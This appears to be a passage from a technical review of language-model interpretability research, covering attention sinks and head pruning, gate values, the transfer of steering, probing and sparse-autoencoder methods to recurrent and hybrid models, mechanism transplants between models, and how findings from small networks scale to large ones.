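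In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) permanently removed heads, starting with those that attended most to the first token. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that the model has to work out in writing. For GSM8K, they removed 12.5% of each model's heads.

| Model | Heads removed for multiple choice | Multiple choice, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
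|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8%, 64.1% | 39.2%, 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9%, 64.3% | 86.1%, 31.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6%, 69.4% | 71.5%, 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3%, 63.1% | 49.1%, 44.5% |

Removing an eighth of Qwen3-4B's heads, chosen for their strong sinks, barely lowered its multiple-choice score but cut its score on maths problems by nearly two thirds. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4 points on average, but 13 on MMLU, when a quarter of its heads were removed. Removing these heads still did less damage than removing the ones picked by two standard pruning methods, at least on multiple choice and maths. A strong sink is therefore some evidence that a head is more expendable than others, but it doesn't show that the head is useless.

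One likely reason is that Sok and colleagues measured the sinks on MMLU questions, at the start of the model's answer. A head could be closed there and open in the middle of a calculation. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, a study from 2024, found a head in Llama 2 7B that was dormant on Wikipedia articles but active on material from the code-sharing site GitHub, which the model predicted considerably worse without it. Averaging hides such a head, because a gate that is fully open at one token in twenty and shut at the rest gives the head an importance of 0.05, the same as a gate that stays at 0.05 throughout.

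The gate value also ignores the size of what passes through the gate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways to spot an inactive head. Attention to the first token identified fewer than 5% of heads as removable on average, missing more than half of those that the other measures found. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, it found 1.5%. The best measure, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer, found 19.5%. A head can be inactive because it attends to several tokens that all have short value vectors, in which case there is no single sink to detect. Output length covers that case too, so it is a safer way than the attention map to judge whether a head contributes anything.

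### From transformers to recurrent and hybrid models

Researchers developed most interpretability methods on transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models:

- *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream, computed as the average difference between examples with and without that behaviour. It worked on the recurrent models, with somewhat smaller effects. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size.
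- The *tuned lens* reads off what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. As in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth.
- *Probing* trains a simple classifier on internal vectors. Paulo and colleagues taught models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned Bob. Classifiers trained on easy questions without Bob could still detect the right answers to hard questions with him, about as well in Mamba as in the transformer.

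They also steered the recurrent state, which isn't possible in a transformer. They computed the difference between a request for French and a request for English and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the response. The model then told its story in French. This agrees with the later finding that the recurrent state controls the language of a hybrid's answers.

The three methods work with the contents of the residual stream, which transformers and these recurrent models both have. They reveal little about which component computed what, and Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that reveal more about this, such as path patching.

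*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal features of a small Pythia transformer and a Mamba model. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of input. Each Pythia feature was paired with the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens was most similar. The average correlation was 0.74, just below the 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random starts. But the closest pairs were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and more complex features matched less well.

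*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found a similarity of 0.78 between activity in Mamba and in a transformer, but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and just 5% of the features could be transferred. Both results can be true because features can respond to the same words but have different effects later in the network. Claims about gates depend on those later effects.

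Two circuits can also share a structure but differ in a detail that affects how to test for them. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba's induction circuit has the same structure as a transformer's, except that Mamba often writes a token's information into its state one position late. Someone who patched the state only at the token's own position could easily conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit.

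Zeng and colleagues also moved a mechanism from one model into another. They replaced the Address block of a one-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model with the one from the smallest Qwen3.5, using linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors. The models come from different companies and use different kinds of recurrent layers. Accuracy was 1% without the block and 92% with the transplanted one. A linear map alone reached only 24%, so the translation alone does not explain the recovery. The reverse transplant also worked. Between two larger models, Qwen's block restored Granite to 94%, but Granite's blocks raised Qwen only from 35% to 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model under the same conditions. Granite's mechanism spans two blocks with an attention layer in between, and Zeng and colleagues had to leave that layer out.

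*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) makes a broader comparison across 12 models, some of them hybrids and some ordinary transformers. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model that has to say where the ball is must first find Alice and then use her name to find the garden. Kale and colleagues copied the vector at the last token into a second story, built so that the model would name a different place depending on whether the vector contained the finished answer, the name "Alice", or the position of the fact about her. In all 12 models, the vector came to carry a usable "Alice", and an attention layer then turned it into a place. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid, attention did 95% of this conversion, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

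Recurrent layers can sometimes retrieve as well. Kale and colleagues changed a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer, and in some hybrids this multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Three of the seven hybrids they tested showed no effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. Afendulev and colleagues found no retrieval through the recurrent state, but they counted correct answers, and a modest shift in the odds may be too small to produce a correct answer.

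A list of mechanisms made for transformers may also be incomplete for other models. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) looked for the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms of binding in three hybrid models. Qwen3.5 relied on position about as much as ordinary transformers do. In the other two models, which were smaller, nearly half of the predictions fitted none of the three mechanisms. It is not yet known whether this is due to an unknown mechanism or to the models' size.

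### Reading a built gate

In a model with explicit gates, anyone with access to the weights can record how open each head's gate is at every token, without patching anything. This would be useful if the recorded value meant what it seems to mean.

Sometimes the gate is there and the model hardly uses it. In the small models of Rizwan and colleagues, the average gate value after training was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' much larger model. The gates in the small models were open most of the time, which may be why the sinks stayed. (The small models had also trained for only 1,500 steps.)

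A second gate can also hide behind the first. Fu and colleagues note that a model with explicit gates may still develop sinks, and that several tokens may serve as sinks at once. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of such tokens, the implicit gate becomes

$$G = 1 - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} A_j$$

A head can be less active than its explicit gate suggests. If the gate is 0.8 but 90% of the head's attention goes to tokens with values near zero, the attention pattern acts as a second gate of about 0.1, and the two together let through about 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%.

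Sok and colleagues identify redundant heads by how much they attend to the first token, which wouldn't work in a model with a sink parameter. They don't know whether such a model has fewer redundant heads or sends the unwanted attention somewhere else. The gate values that Fu and colleagues measured make the second more likely, since gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next also have many nearly closed heads. Removing those heads would be a better test.

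Developers can also train on the gate values, which might make them harder to interpret because a high value may partly reflect a training penalty rather than how much the model needs the head. Fu and colleagues penalized unequal use of the heads in a layer, which raised the average benchmark score of their 2-billion-parameter models by about 1.4 points, both with ordinary attention and with explicit gates. When they applied the same penalty to models that had already finished training, the dominant heads kept their high values and the other heads' values rose to match, so the researchers had to exempt the dominant heads.

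Even an accurate gate value measures only how strongly a head reads. Qwen3.5 has explicit gates on its attention output, but the choice between "mango" and "banana" comes from the Address block through the query. Recording only the gates would show that layer 19 was open, but not which entry it was reading.

### From four heads to a thousand

A sceptic can fairly object that the most direct evidence for learned input and output gates comes from networks with four attention heads, trained only on the task that required those gates. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and has to continue any kind of text, so it might do the same job in several ways at once, or in a way that no small network would find.

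Zeng and colleagues studied one mechanism in six sizes of Qwen3.5. They removed the Address blocks to see whether retrieval depended on them. In a separate test, they replaced the blocks' output with output from another prompt to see whether it could redirect the answer.

| Parameters | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1 | 6% | 99% |
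| 2 billion | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27 billion | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35 billion (3 billion active per token) | 3 | 34% | 75% |

The smallest model needs the block for retrieval. The 27-billion-parameter model can retrieve without any of its five blocks. Transplanting just one of them doesn't redirect its answer, but transplanting all five together does nearly every time. The largest model doesn't follow this trend, perhaps because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model depends on one mechanism.

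An experimenter could easily misjudge the Address block in the 9-billion-parameter model. On the basic version of the task, removing the block cut layer 19's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the entry without it. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the block does nothing, and one who looked only at layer 19's attention map would expect the model to fail. Only the transplant showed that the block normally decides the answer.

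Other studies suggest that small models are a special case. Sok and colleagues found that removing a single head with a weak sink did the most damage in Gemma-3-4B, which has 272 heads, compared with 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. They think fewer heads leave less redundancy, and a network with four heads has hardly any. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 model and found that the heads behaved similarly up to 7 billion parameters but differently at 14 billion.

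The objection about single tasks also has some support. Zeng and colleagues replaced the earliest recurrent layers of the 9-billion-parameter model with a simple linear map. The model still retrieved every value, so those layers seem to do almost nothing complicated on this task. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so a description of those layers based on the retrieval task would have missed most of what they do.

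Still, models of every size had a signal that selects the entry to read, and transplanting it redirected at least 70% of answers. The number of parts carrying the signal changed with size, as did whether the model had a backup. Studying small networks can therefore suggest which signal to look for in larger ones, but it is a poor guide to where the signal will be or how many components share it. To allow for this, researchers could adapt the Brown group's tests by giving a pretrained model the same Store and Ignore instructions and patching the keys of many heads together.
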